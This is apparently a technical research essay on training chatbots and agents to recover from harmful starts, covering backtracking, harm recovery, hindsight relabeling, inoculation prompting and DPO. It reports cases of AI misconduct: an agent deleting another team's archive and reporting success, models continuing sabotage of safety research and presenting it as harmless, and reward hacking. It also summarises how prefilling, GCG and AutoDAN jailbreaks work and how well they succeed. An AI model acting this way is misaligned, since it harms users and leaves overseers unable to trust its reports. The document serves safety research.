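Every correction described so far takes effect before the harmful action. If a deployed agent deletes the design team's archive anyway, its next step is what matters. In the original drive run, the agent just checked the free space and reported success. Research on recovering from a bad start began with chatbots, where the bad start is a few words of text.

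### Safety a few words deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) showed that safety training at the time changed little beyond the start of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The same model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot".

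An attacker can do the reverse and start the answer with a harmful opening, which is called a prefilling attack. It works because the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ splits into two factors:

$$\pi_\theta(h \mid x) = \pi_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its first token, $h_1$, unlikely, while the rest of the answer remains almost certain once that token appears. Ordinary training data does little to change this, because people don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat behaved harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

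Qi and colleagues therefore trained the model on answers that start badly and turn around. Each example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. They kept only the first $k$ tokens of $h$, a *harmful prefix*, and minimized

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

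The loss mask is 0 on the harmful prefix and 1 on the refusal, so the model learns to refuse after such an opening without learning to write it. The second term trains the model on its own earlier answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$, to keep its behavior on them the same. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2. In half the cases $k$ was 0, which is ordinary refusal training, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100.

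Training with only 256 harmful examples cut the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token attack from 57.0% to 4.5%. It also helped against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters that makes the model start by agreeing. GCG's success rate on one test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

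### Withdrawing text

After this training, the user still sees the harmful opening. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a reset token. When the model writes this token, the software removes all earlier text from the reply, and the model starts again. The removed text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model avoid repeating it.

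The first training stage resembles the previous method in that the target starts with the reset token and the unsafe opening is excluded from the loss. A safety classifier checks random openings of an unsafe answer until one is recognizably unsafe. After this stage alone, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. The improvement came from preference training (DPO), which taught the model to prefer resetting from an unsafe opening to finishing the unsafe answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer to resetting into an unsafe one.

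Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time with backtracking and 5.2% of the time when trained on the same data without it. (The paper's abstract gives 6.1% instead of 5.2%, but in the detailed results 6.1% is the score of a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, with backtracking, compared with 10.8% without it.) Prefilling attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time instead of 85.0%. Backtracking was weaker against AutoDAN, which writes long prompts in the style of handmade jailbreaks and still succeeded 37% of the time. Llama reset in 84.5% of all AutoDAN attacks, so in at least a fifth of all AutoDAN attacks it must have reset and then given a harmful answer anyway.

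Throwing away a whole reply is wasteful if only one sentence is bad. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a marker, copy the offending passage, write a second marker and supply a replacement, leaving the rest of the answer intact. Prefilling attacks on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 succeeded 5.7% of the time after this training, compared with 61.0% for the standard chat version. The loss excludes the first occurrence of the bad passage but includes the copy, because the copy identifies what to remove. The model therefore learns to write harmful text, but only as a quotation that it is about to replace.

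### Turning back in the middle of reasoning

Reasoning models are sensitive to how their private reasoning begins. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of reasoning from a small, unsafe model and had a 32-billion-parameter model continue from them. The larger model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

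Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning to teach models to recover from such openings. For some harmful requests, the model has to continue from reasoning that is heading toward compliance. For some harmless ones, it has to continue from reasoning that is heading toward a refusal, so it also practices turning back from excessive caution. The model attempts each prompt several times, and a reward $R_i$ scores the final answer of attempt $i$. Leaving out some limits on the size of each update, training follows

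$$\sum_i \sum_{t > \ell} \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t}), \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$ and $\ell$ is the length of the supplied opening. The sum starts after the opening, so a good final answer never makes the flawed reasoning more likely. Peng and colleagues discard a prompt if every attempt at it scores zero, which means that the method can only strengthen a recovery the model already manages occasionally.

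The table compares an 8-billion-parameter model after RECAP with the same model after the same reinforcement learning without flawed openings.

| Test | Without flawed openings | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered safely | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same requests, with unsafe reasoning supplied | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Jailbreak prompts answered safely (WildJailbreak) | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts that look risky (XSTest) | 78.0% | 91.9% |

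The last two rows are the most useful because those tests gave the model no reasoning to start from. Practice at recovering from bad openings also improved answers the model began itself, and its mathematics scores did not fall.

### An action has to be undone in the world

These methods can help an agent until it calls a tool. The thought "The archive is the biggest folder, so I'll delete it" does no harm if the model reconsiders in the next sentence. Once the command has run, the drive has changed, and writing a reset token won't bring the folder back. (Nor will a refusal in words help if the agent calls the tool anyway, a failure covered later.)

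A chatbot's reset would even do damage here. Removing everything before the reset from the user's view would hide the deletion, and removing it from the agent's context too would leave an agent that doesn't know why a folder is missing. An agent that has caused harm should stop the harmful activity, undo what it can, limit the remaining damage and tell the user. In the drive run, a recovery could look like this, assuming that the shared drive keeps deleted folders for 30 days without counting them as used space:

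| Step | Thought and action | Tool output | In the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Deletes `render-archive` | "60 GB freed." | No |
| 4 | "I deleted design's archive, and their note said to ask first. I need to see whether I can restore it." Lists the trash | `render-archive`, 60 GB, 29 days left | Yes |
| 5 | "It's still there." Restores the folder | "Restored." | Yes |
| 6 | "It was 60 GB at the start, so I'll compare." Lists the folders | `render-archive`, 60 GB | Yes |
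| 7 | "`cache` holds 45 GB of temporary files, which is enough." Clears `cache` | "45 GB freed." | Yes |
| 8 | Reports to the user | | Yes |

The final message should mention the mistake: "I freed 45 GB by clearing `cache`. Before that, I deleted `render-archive` without asking the design team. I have restored it and its size matches, but I haven't checked the individual files. Could you let them know?"

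If the trash is empty, the agent should avoid writing to the drive, because new files could overwrite data that a specialist might still recover. It can look for a backup, and it should tell the user immediately instead of finishing the cleanup first. If step 3 had emailed a link to the archive to an outsider, the agent could disable the link but not recall the email or any copy the outsider had made. The training data needs all three cases, since an agent that has only seen successful restorations may learn to report a restoration even when none happened. Knowing in advance which tools' actions can be undone also helps, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions.

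Judging a recovery is partly a matter of taste. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as the path to a safe state that people would rate most highly. Its eight qualities for judging a plan, which include speed, focus, avoiding new harms, communication and respect for the user's choices, come from the reasons that 20 annotators gave for preferring one plan to another. In 1,130 comparisons, people generally preferred quick, targeted plans to thorough ones. But pairs of people who judged the same plans agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15).

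Li and colleagues used these judgments to train a model that ranks an agent's recovery plans before it acts. On 50 computer tasks that start after something has gone wrong, people preferred the resulting recoveries to the unaided agent's by 120 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. The agent's own parameters did not change, so removing the ranking model would remove the benefit. The method also assumes that something else has already detected the harm. In the drive run, nothing raises an alarm, so the agent itself has to recognize "60 GB freed" as a sign of harm.

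### Agents that inherit a bad run

Some current models change course without special recovery training. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which the agent had already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam. The model then chose whether to repair the harm, pause for review, continue or escalate. With a neutral prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose a harmful option, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios.

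Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model to stay consistent with its earlier strategy raised the share of harmful choices to 96% for GPT-5.5 and 91% for Opus 4.7. The sentence had little effect when the earlier actions were safe. Real prompts often contain milder versions of it, such as "stick to the plan", so recovery data should include some of these prompts. However, the test used multiple-choice questions with reasoning switched off, and it provides little evidence of whether a model could carry out the repair.

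*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a more realistic test that placed Claude models in the middle of research runs that another model had begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued a run that contained earlier reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An agent that does this fails to tell the user about the harm, and telling the user is the only part of recovery that is always possible.

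Attempts to recover can also cause new harm. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that operate simulated apps by writing code. When a block of code crashes halfway, its first few actions have already taken effect, and the agent usually rewrites the block and runs it again. Of 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 led to a harmful recovery. In 20 of these the agent repeated an action, and in the others it deleted data or took a new wrong action, such as ordering the wrong product. In three cases the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. The agent had not repaired the damage by the end of the run in any of the 30 cases. The failures were ordinary programming errors, mostly by older models, and the study involved no safety training.

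For this reason, steps 4 and 6 of the drive recovery only read the state of the drive. An agent that assumed the worst and copied an old backup over the archive could destroy the newest files.

Ordinary software may undo an agent's actions more reliably than a trained habit. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Leymann and colleagues, 2026) adds a log-based recovery layer to the program that runs the agent, and reports that on complex problems this needs less time and fewer tokens than recovery by a language model, by a factor of 1.5 to 8 or more. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a note about what went wrong. This is the closest agent counterpart to the reset token, though it is meant for stalled tasks, not harm. Neither approach can recall a sent email, and the model still has to notice that something is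 wrong.

### Training on synthesized recoveries

The largest experiment that trains agents to recover concerns failed tasks, not safety. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, work with agents that operate a computer through its screens and make mistakes such as misreading a window or pursuing the wrong subgoal. They built their training data, called RoTS, as follows:

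1. Three existing agents attempt 20,000 tasks many times. Runs of the same task form a tree, with shared beginnings and separate endings.
2. On a failed branch, a model locates the likely mistake and writes advice based on how neighboring attempts went.
3. Software replays the recorded actions to return the computer to the state of the error, and an agent continues from there with the advice.
4. Other models remove incorrect steps and inconsistent replays.
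5. Training covers only the current thought and action. The earlier steps, including the mistake, stay in the context but outside the loss.

The trained agent never sees the advice, which serves the same purpose as the deleted critique in a rewritten run. The advice carries the same risk of hindsight leakage, because it may rely on facts that came up in a neighboring attempt but not in the failed run.

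Bu and colleagues tested recovery by having agents take over runs that had already gone wrong. The 32-billion-parameter RoTS agent finished 41.8% of tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 33.2% when it took over five steps after. OpenCUA-32B, an open agent of similar size, finished 37.2% and 25.9%. Recovery depended on more than noticing the mistake. GPT-5.1 alone and GPT-5.1 paired with a small model that handles the clicking both recognized about 34% of errors, but when they took over five steps after the mistake, GPT-5.1 alone finished 11.2% of tasks and the pair finished 29.1%.

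A safety version of RoTS would need a different verifier, because RoTS counts a recovery as successful if the task gets done. An agent that deletes the archive, ignores the deletion and then clears `cache` would pass.

### Does the agent learn to err first?

A recovery run contains a mistake followed by a good outcome, so a model trained on it might learn to make the mistake as well as recover from it. Masking excludes the mistake from the loss, so the model isn't directly trained to repeat it. Qi, Zhang, Peng and Bu all do this in their supervised or reinforcement-learning losses, but none of their main experiments removes the mask to measure how much it helps.

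Preference training needs more care, because it has no mask on the opening. DPO works on the difference between the log-probabilities of two outputs. In Zhang and colleagues' pairs, both outputs start with the same opening $p$. Writing $y^+$ for the safe answer and $q$ for the rest of the unsafe one, the difference is

$$\log \pi_\theta(p, \text{reset}, y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(p, q \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{reset}, y^+ \mid x, p) - \log \pi_\theta(q \mid x, p)$$

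The probability of the opening $p$ cancels out, so these pairs teach the model what to do after $p$ but not to avoid it. After this training, Llama reset on 49.9% of safety prompts, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only 5.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some of the resets are false alarms after a safe opening, so the figure doesn't prove that the model now starts badly more often. For a chatbot, the resets added about a second of waiting on these prompts, but an agent that reset as often would repeatedly delete and restore folders.

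One remedy is to rank three outcomes instead of two. *ERPO* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) trains a chatbot on a ranking that puts sound reasoning from the start first, a flawed opening with a correction second, and an unsafe answer last. In its tests on Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN attacks on one set of harmful requests succeeded 82% of the time against a backtracking model and never against the ERPO model. The ranking can't have contributed much to this result, because an earlier stage that taught the model to reason about safety rules before answering had already brought the rate down to 2%.

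The same order suits the drive run. Clearing `cache` ranks first, deleting the archive and then restoring it ranks second, and deleting it and reporting success ranks last. SCOPE's reward is zero for both runs that delete the archive, so an agent that has already deleted it gains nothing by restoring it. Giving full reward to a repaired run would be worse, because the agent would then have no reason to avoid the deletion.

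A developer should measure how often the agent errs as well as how often it recovers, because

$$P(\text{lasting harm}) = P(\text{error})\,\big(1 - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{error})\big)$$

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 2% of runs and never recovers. After training, it recovers 90% of the time but makes the mistake in 25% of runs. Lasting harm has risen from 2% to 2.5% of runs, but a test that starts after the mistake would show only that recovery improved from 0% to 90%.

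The proportion of recovery data matters too. Peng and colleagues got the best balance when half of the prompts had flawed openings. When every safety prompt had one, the model did not learn to begin safely on its own, and its safety score dropped, though it stayed above that of the model trained without any. Bu and colleagues found that a much smaller share worked best. Their 7-billion-parameter agent completed 21.4% of OSWorld tasks when 10% of the data showed an agent reflecting on a mistake, but 14.8% when 30% did, which was fewer than with none. Their agents sometimes wasted steps by reflecting too much. This is a different problem from making mistakes on purpose, but it also comes from training on too many repaired runs.

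### Whose mistakes should the data contain?

Most harmful prefixes come from a model other than the one in training, and an agent may never make those particular mistakes. For text, the source of the prefix seems to matter little. Peng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with flawed reasoning supplied as the opening of its responses. The trained model answered 90.7% of jailbreak prompts safely when that reasoning came from a model in the Qwen family and 89.9% when it came from a Llama model, compared with 80.7% without flawed openings. Whether the supplied reasoning was flawed or safe mattered far more. With safe reasoning, the model did worse than with none, probably because it could earn the reward by going along with what it was given.

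An agent recovered more often after training on recoveries from agents' mistakes than from people's. Bu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 90,000 ordinary steps from human demonstrations and varied the other 10,000 steps. After a mistake, the agent finished 10.4% of tasks when those were more ordinary steps, 11.5% when they showed people reflecting on their own slips, and 19.5% when they were RoTS recoveries from agents' mistakes. People tend to misclick and notice at once, whereas agents tend to follow a bad plan for several steps. But the two kinds of recovery data also differ in who wrote the recovery, so the type of mistake may not explain the whole gain.

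Neither experiment trained a model on its own mistakes. Peng and colleagues' two sources were both outside models, and the errors in RoTS came from agents other than those Bu and colleagues trained. An agent's own mistakes could matter more than a chatbot's because they determine what the agent knows when it has to recover. An agent that deletes the archive without opening the note has no reason to look in the trash, and a recovery that begins "their note said to ask first" can't teach it to find a reason, because that recovery assumes the agent has read the note.

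## Can a failed run be relabeled instead of rewritten?

Rewriting a run requires writing a safe step and often running the environment again. *Hindsight relabeling* takes less work because it keeps the recorded actions and changes only the goal or label attached to them. The technique comes from robotics, where a failed run has usually missed its target. An unsafe run is a different kind of failure, and relabeling it can make things worse.

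### Turning a miss into a hit

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net. The shot failed, but it would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so it is still a good example of how to send a puck to that spot.

Their agent receives a goal $g$ along with the current state $s_t$. After a run that ends in state $s_T$, the software stores every step twice:

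$$(s_t, g, a_t, r(s_t, a_t, g), s_{t+1}) \quad\text{and}\quad (s_t, g', a_t, r(s_t, a_t, g'), s_{t+1}), \qquad g' = m(s_T)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $m$ gives a goal that the final state satisfies. Only the reward needs recalculating; the action and the next state stay the same, because a goal influences what the agent chooses but not how the world responds.

Suppose an agent has to flip three switches from 000 to 111. Each step earns −1 unless it reaches the goal, which earns 0. The agent flips the first two switches and stops at 110, so its rewards are −1 and −1. If the goal is relabeled as 110, the rewards become −1 and 0, and the agent has its first example of success. In a larger version of this puzzle, a standard learning algorithm could handle up to 13 switches without relabeling and up to 50 with it.

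### Relabeling a language agent's run

A language agent's goal is a written request, so relabeling a failed run means working out which request it would have satisfied. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compares seven suppliers and finds one just above the user's price limit. The comparison is sound and would correctly answer a slightly different request.

Ding calls a new request $\hat{g}$ a *valid hindsight goal* for a run if it meets two conditions. The tool outputs must support every factual claim that $\hat{g}$ implies, and two separate judge models must each be confident enough that the run carries out $\hat{g}$ successfully. The pipeline has four stages:

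1. A detector sorts the failure into one of six types and discards runs with serious faults, such as invented observations, or with nothing useful in them.
2. An extractor lists what the agent actually achieved.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a request to match, with up to three attempts, and Qwen2.5-72B checks it. A fallback lets through some requests that only the first model accepted.
4. Software files the unchanged run under the new request.

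The pipeline accepted 2,144 of 3,000 failed web runs and cost about $3. Qwen2.5-7B completed 17.8% of new web tasks after training on successful runs alone, and 26.5% after training on the relabeled runs as well. Human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of accepted requests valid. Without the confidence threshold, the share of invalid requests rose from 2.9% to 15.0% and task completion fell to 22.3%. With random requests attached to the runs, the model still completed 20.4% of tasks, so some of the gain probably has little to do with finding the right goal.

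*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani et al., 2025) also has a model write a new task for a failed run, but then reruns the agent on that task, so the agent knows the new goal as it acts. This turns about half of the failures into successes. BREW uses the runs to write recipes that the agent can look up, so the model's parameters don't change.

Without a second run, relabeled data is off-policy, because the agent chose its actions while following a different instruction. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in robots by comparing the probability of the robot's actions under the new and old instructions. The ratio was typically 0.94 for a single step, but its product over a full run was typically about $2 \times 10^{-12}$, so they corrected each step separately. On a real robot arm, their method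 raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 practice runs, compared with 22% for the same reinforcement learning without relabeling.

In one simulated task, a robot that could not close a microwave learned to do it after training that included failed runs relabeled as other tasks, such as opening the microwave. Xu and colleagues suspect that it reused what it had learned about the door. This kind of transfer is useful in robotics, but it is a reason for caution when relabeling a run in which an agent deleted another team's files, because what the agent learns from that run could also carry over to other tasks.

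### Three ways to relabel the drive run

AgentHER, BREW and the robot study all measure task success. No published study appears to have relabeled the goals of unsafe agent runs and then tested whether the trained agent was safe.

The drive run doesn't fit the original idea well, because it didn't miss its goal. The user asked for 40 GB and got 60. A developer could still relabel the run in three ways:

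| What changes | Example | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Delete design's archive. Don't bother asking them." | To carry out a harmful request |
| The label | "The following run is unsafe," placed before the original request | To delete the archive when the label is present |
| The permission | "Design has approved deleting its archive; please do it." | To delete the archive when its owner has agreed |

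Under the new goal, the run shows an agent correctly following a harmful instruction instead of acting carelessly. AgentHER's definition would accept this relabeling because the tool outputs confirm that the archive existed and belonged to design, and the agent did delete it without asking. The same definition would reject the new permission because nothing in the tool outputs shows that design agreed. The definition tests whether a request fits the record, so a harmful request can pass.

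AgentHER's severity filter can't replace a safety check, because it discards "catastrophic tool misuse" but keeps constraint violations, which made up 30.7% of the web failures. Exceeding a price limit and ignoring an owner's note are both constraint violations. Relabeling a run with a vaguer goal, such as "Free up 60 GB", doesn't make the run safe either, because the harm is still in it even though the new goal omits it.

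The new permission is the most promising change because it makes the deletion right, but the recorded thought may still be "The archive is the biggest folder, so I'll delete it." That thought doesn't depend on the permission, so the model can learn to produce it without checking for one. To prevent this, the developer would have to rewrite the thought and add a matching run in which design hasn't agreed and the agent leaves the archive alone, so relabeling would save little work.

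### Marking runs as good or bad

According to *Learning From Failure* (2024), on difficult tasks, training only on successful runs can throw away more than 60% of the data. Its method, negative-aware training (NAT), keeps the failures and adds a label, either a prefix or a suffix, that tells the model whether to produce a successful run. At test time, the developer asks for a successful one. This improved results in mathematics and question answering. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *NAT* that the method beat SFT, DPO and PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning.

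Ding's experiments were less encouraging. Qwen2.5-7B completed 13.9% of web tasks after training on unlabeled failed runs, and 14.5% when each run began with a note that the attempt had failed. This is a weak test of NAT, though, because the training set appears to have contained only failures, and a model can't learn from labels to tell good runs from bad without examples of both.

For safety, the trouble is that the model still learns the unsafe behavior and relies on the label to keep it contained. If the label is missing in deployment, the model may behave roughly like a mixture:

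$$\pi(a \mid h) \approx P(\text{safe} \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, \text{safe}) + P(\text{unsafe} \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h, \text{unsafe})$$

Suppose the agent deletes the archive 2% of the time under the "safe" label and 90% of the time under the "unsafe" label. If it treats an unlabeled request as equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it deletes the archive 46% of the time. An attacker could also put the "unsafe" label in an email that the agent reads. And labeling the whole run "unsafe" marks its good steps as unsafe too, including opening the note.

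*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels runs with a description of how they will be evaluated. The aim is for a model trained under weak checks to behave better when the label describes stricter ones. So far, only two small experiments support the method.

### Asking for the bad behavior during training

*Inoculation prompting* deliberately uses something very close to the harmful new goal. The developer adds an instruction to the prompt that requests the unwanted behavior, trains on the unchanged response, and leaves the instruction out in deployment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as replacing each training pair $(x, y)$ with $(x', y)$, where $x'$ is the prompt with the request added.

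The usual explanation is that a model has little to learn from a response it already expects. In the drive run, the model gave the deletion a probability of 0.2. With a single choice among actions, training pushes up the deletion's score in proportion to

$$1 - \pi_\theta(\text{delete} \mid h)$$

which is 0.8. If the request says to delete the largest folder no matter who owns it, the probability might already be 0.95, and the push falls to 0.05. Most of the change that would have made the model more likely to delete folders in general never happens.

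Wichers and colleagues tested this on *reward hacking*, in which a model passes the tests without solving the problem. They trained a small Qwen model on code that worked only for the test case shown. With two of their four inoculation prompts, it wrote more correct solutions than before training, even though all its training examples were cheats. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two other Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every training run with such a prompt, and almost never after it was removed.

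Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated this effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong prompts reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3% in three models.

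Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. An agent trained this way on the drive run might avoid becoming malicious in general but still delete archives. Preventing the deletion seems to require a more specific prompt. Mallen argues in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general prompts work well when the model produces its own runs during reinforcement learning, while training on stored runs requires specific ones. Wichers and colleagues list the need to know the unwanted behavior in advance as a limitation. This matters less for a diagnosed trajectory, because the critic has already described what went wrong.

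### How the behavior comes back

An inoculated model can behave well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on the new permission in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the questions mentioned preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the prompt specified that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and GPT-4o barely did (0.3%).

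Even an instruction with the opposite meaning can act as a trigger. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of ten trained models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers. Under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the claims returned at substantial rates, though the rates varied a lot between models. An agent trained on "Design has approved deleting its archive" might therefore delete the archive when it reads "Design has not approved deleting its archive".

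Training a model on responses it wrote itself can reduce the problem but doesn't remove it. After GPT-4.1 was inoculated against giving false answers to trivia questions, it still gave misaligned answers under the original training prompt 11.6% of the time if it had written the training responses itself, and 21.6% of the time if Qwen3-32B had written them. Training on self-written responses also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

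Part of the apparent benefit may come from using different prompts in training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about Venus, sometimes suppressed a behavior too. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted behavior along with the unwanted one. Rephrasing the prompt thousands of ways usually restored the wanted behavior but often brought back the unwanted one. With insecure code, rephrasing eliminated the protection against emergent misalignment.

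Small changes in the prompt's wording can also matter. Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers, using the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct". Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt far less effective. They also report that inoculation sometimes makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests, which is the risk that the model learns a harmful new goal. Replacing the prompt with a different kind of training may not avoid these problems. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate against the emergent misalignment that reward hacking can cause.

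Even when inoculation works, it doesn't show the model a better action. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about models that agree with false claims. These models need to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing, and inoculation rarely taught them to do so. Likewise, adding a prompt to the original drive run can't show the agent clearing `cache`. If a critic has already found the bad step, masking it and everything after it removes the push toward deletion without creating a trigger. Inoculation makes more sense when the good and bad parts of a response are hard to separate, as in code that teaches correct syntax while cheating on a test.

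### Sampling under one prompt, training under another

*Recontextualization* means sampling a response with one prompt and training on it with another. To prevent reward hacking, a developer can sample with an ordinary prompt and train with one that permits hacking. Wichers and colleagues say that Azarbal and others reduced reward hacking this way during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues instead sample good behavior with a paragraph about values in the prompt, then delete that paragraph for training to make the behavior the default.

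The same operation can make bad behavior the default, even if every training example ends well. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each included one incorrect test. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for the incorrect ones, and it did so 28% of the time. They kept only the honest solutions, many of which they checked by hand, and trained the model on them without that instruction. The model then cheated more often than before training. When they kept the instruction during training, cheating decreased.

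The likely cause is the reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of the honest responses mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The effect depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same data, though still more than it did after training with the original prompt.

An agent told to free space by any means might consider deleting `render-archive`, decide that clearing `cache` is enough, and clear only that. The run would pass every check on the agent's actions. If the developer then relabels the run with the ordinary request and trains on it, the model also learns to consider deleting another team's archive whenever a drive is full.

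## How are unsafe and corrected runs paired for preference training?

Rewriting and relabeling each produce a single record for the model to imitate. Preference training uses a pair, with the correction as the preferred output and the unsafe behavior as the rejected one. The developer has to decide how much of the run to include in each record.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to simplify an older procedure, in which developers first trained a separate model to score outputs and then used reinforcement learning to maximize the score. DPO trains directly on the pairs. For a context $h$, a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, the loss is

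$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}$$

averaged over all pairs. Its parts are:

- $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the policy from just before DPO. Each logarithm measures how far training has moved the probability of one output.
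- $m$, the *margin*, which is how much more the preferred output has gained than the rejected one.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns the scaled margin into a number between 0 and 1. The theory behind DPO treats this number as the probability that a person would prefer $y^+$.
- $\beta$, which sets how closely the policy has to stay to the reference model.

In the drive run, the model gave probability 0.2 to deleting the archive and 0.3 to clearing the cache. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. If training raises the probability of clearing the cache to 0.6 and lowers that of deleting the archive to 0.05, the margin becomes $\ln 2 + \ln 4 = \ln 8 \approx 2.08$. With $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.118, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only to 0.595, so training keeps pushing the policy further from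 the reference model.

The gradient shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid h) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid h)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is large when the margin is negative and shrinks as the margin grows, so training concentrates on pairs the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

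Both outputs must follow the same context. The derivation starts from a reward $r$ that the policy should maximize without moving too far from the reference model. For the best such policy,

$$r(h, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)} + \beta \log Z(h)$$

$Z(h)$ takes too much computation to calculate, but it depends only on the context, so it cancels when one output's reward is subtracted from the other's, as long as both outputs have the same context. Two whole runs meet this requirement if they start from the same instruction. A *branch pair*, which is a safe and an unsafe action at the same step of the same run, also shares everything the agent had seen by then.

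### Ten differences or one

The probability of a run is a product over its steps, so the margin between two whole runs is a sum:

$$m = \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+)} - \sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^- \mid h_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^- \mid h_t^-)}$$

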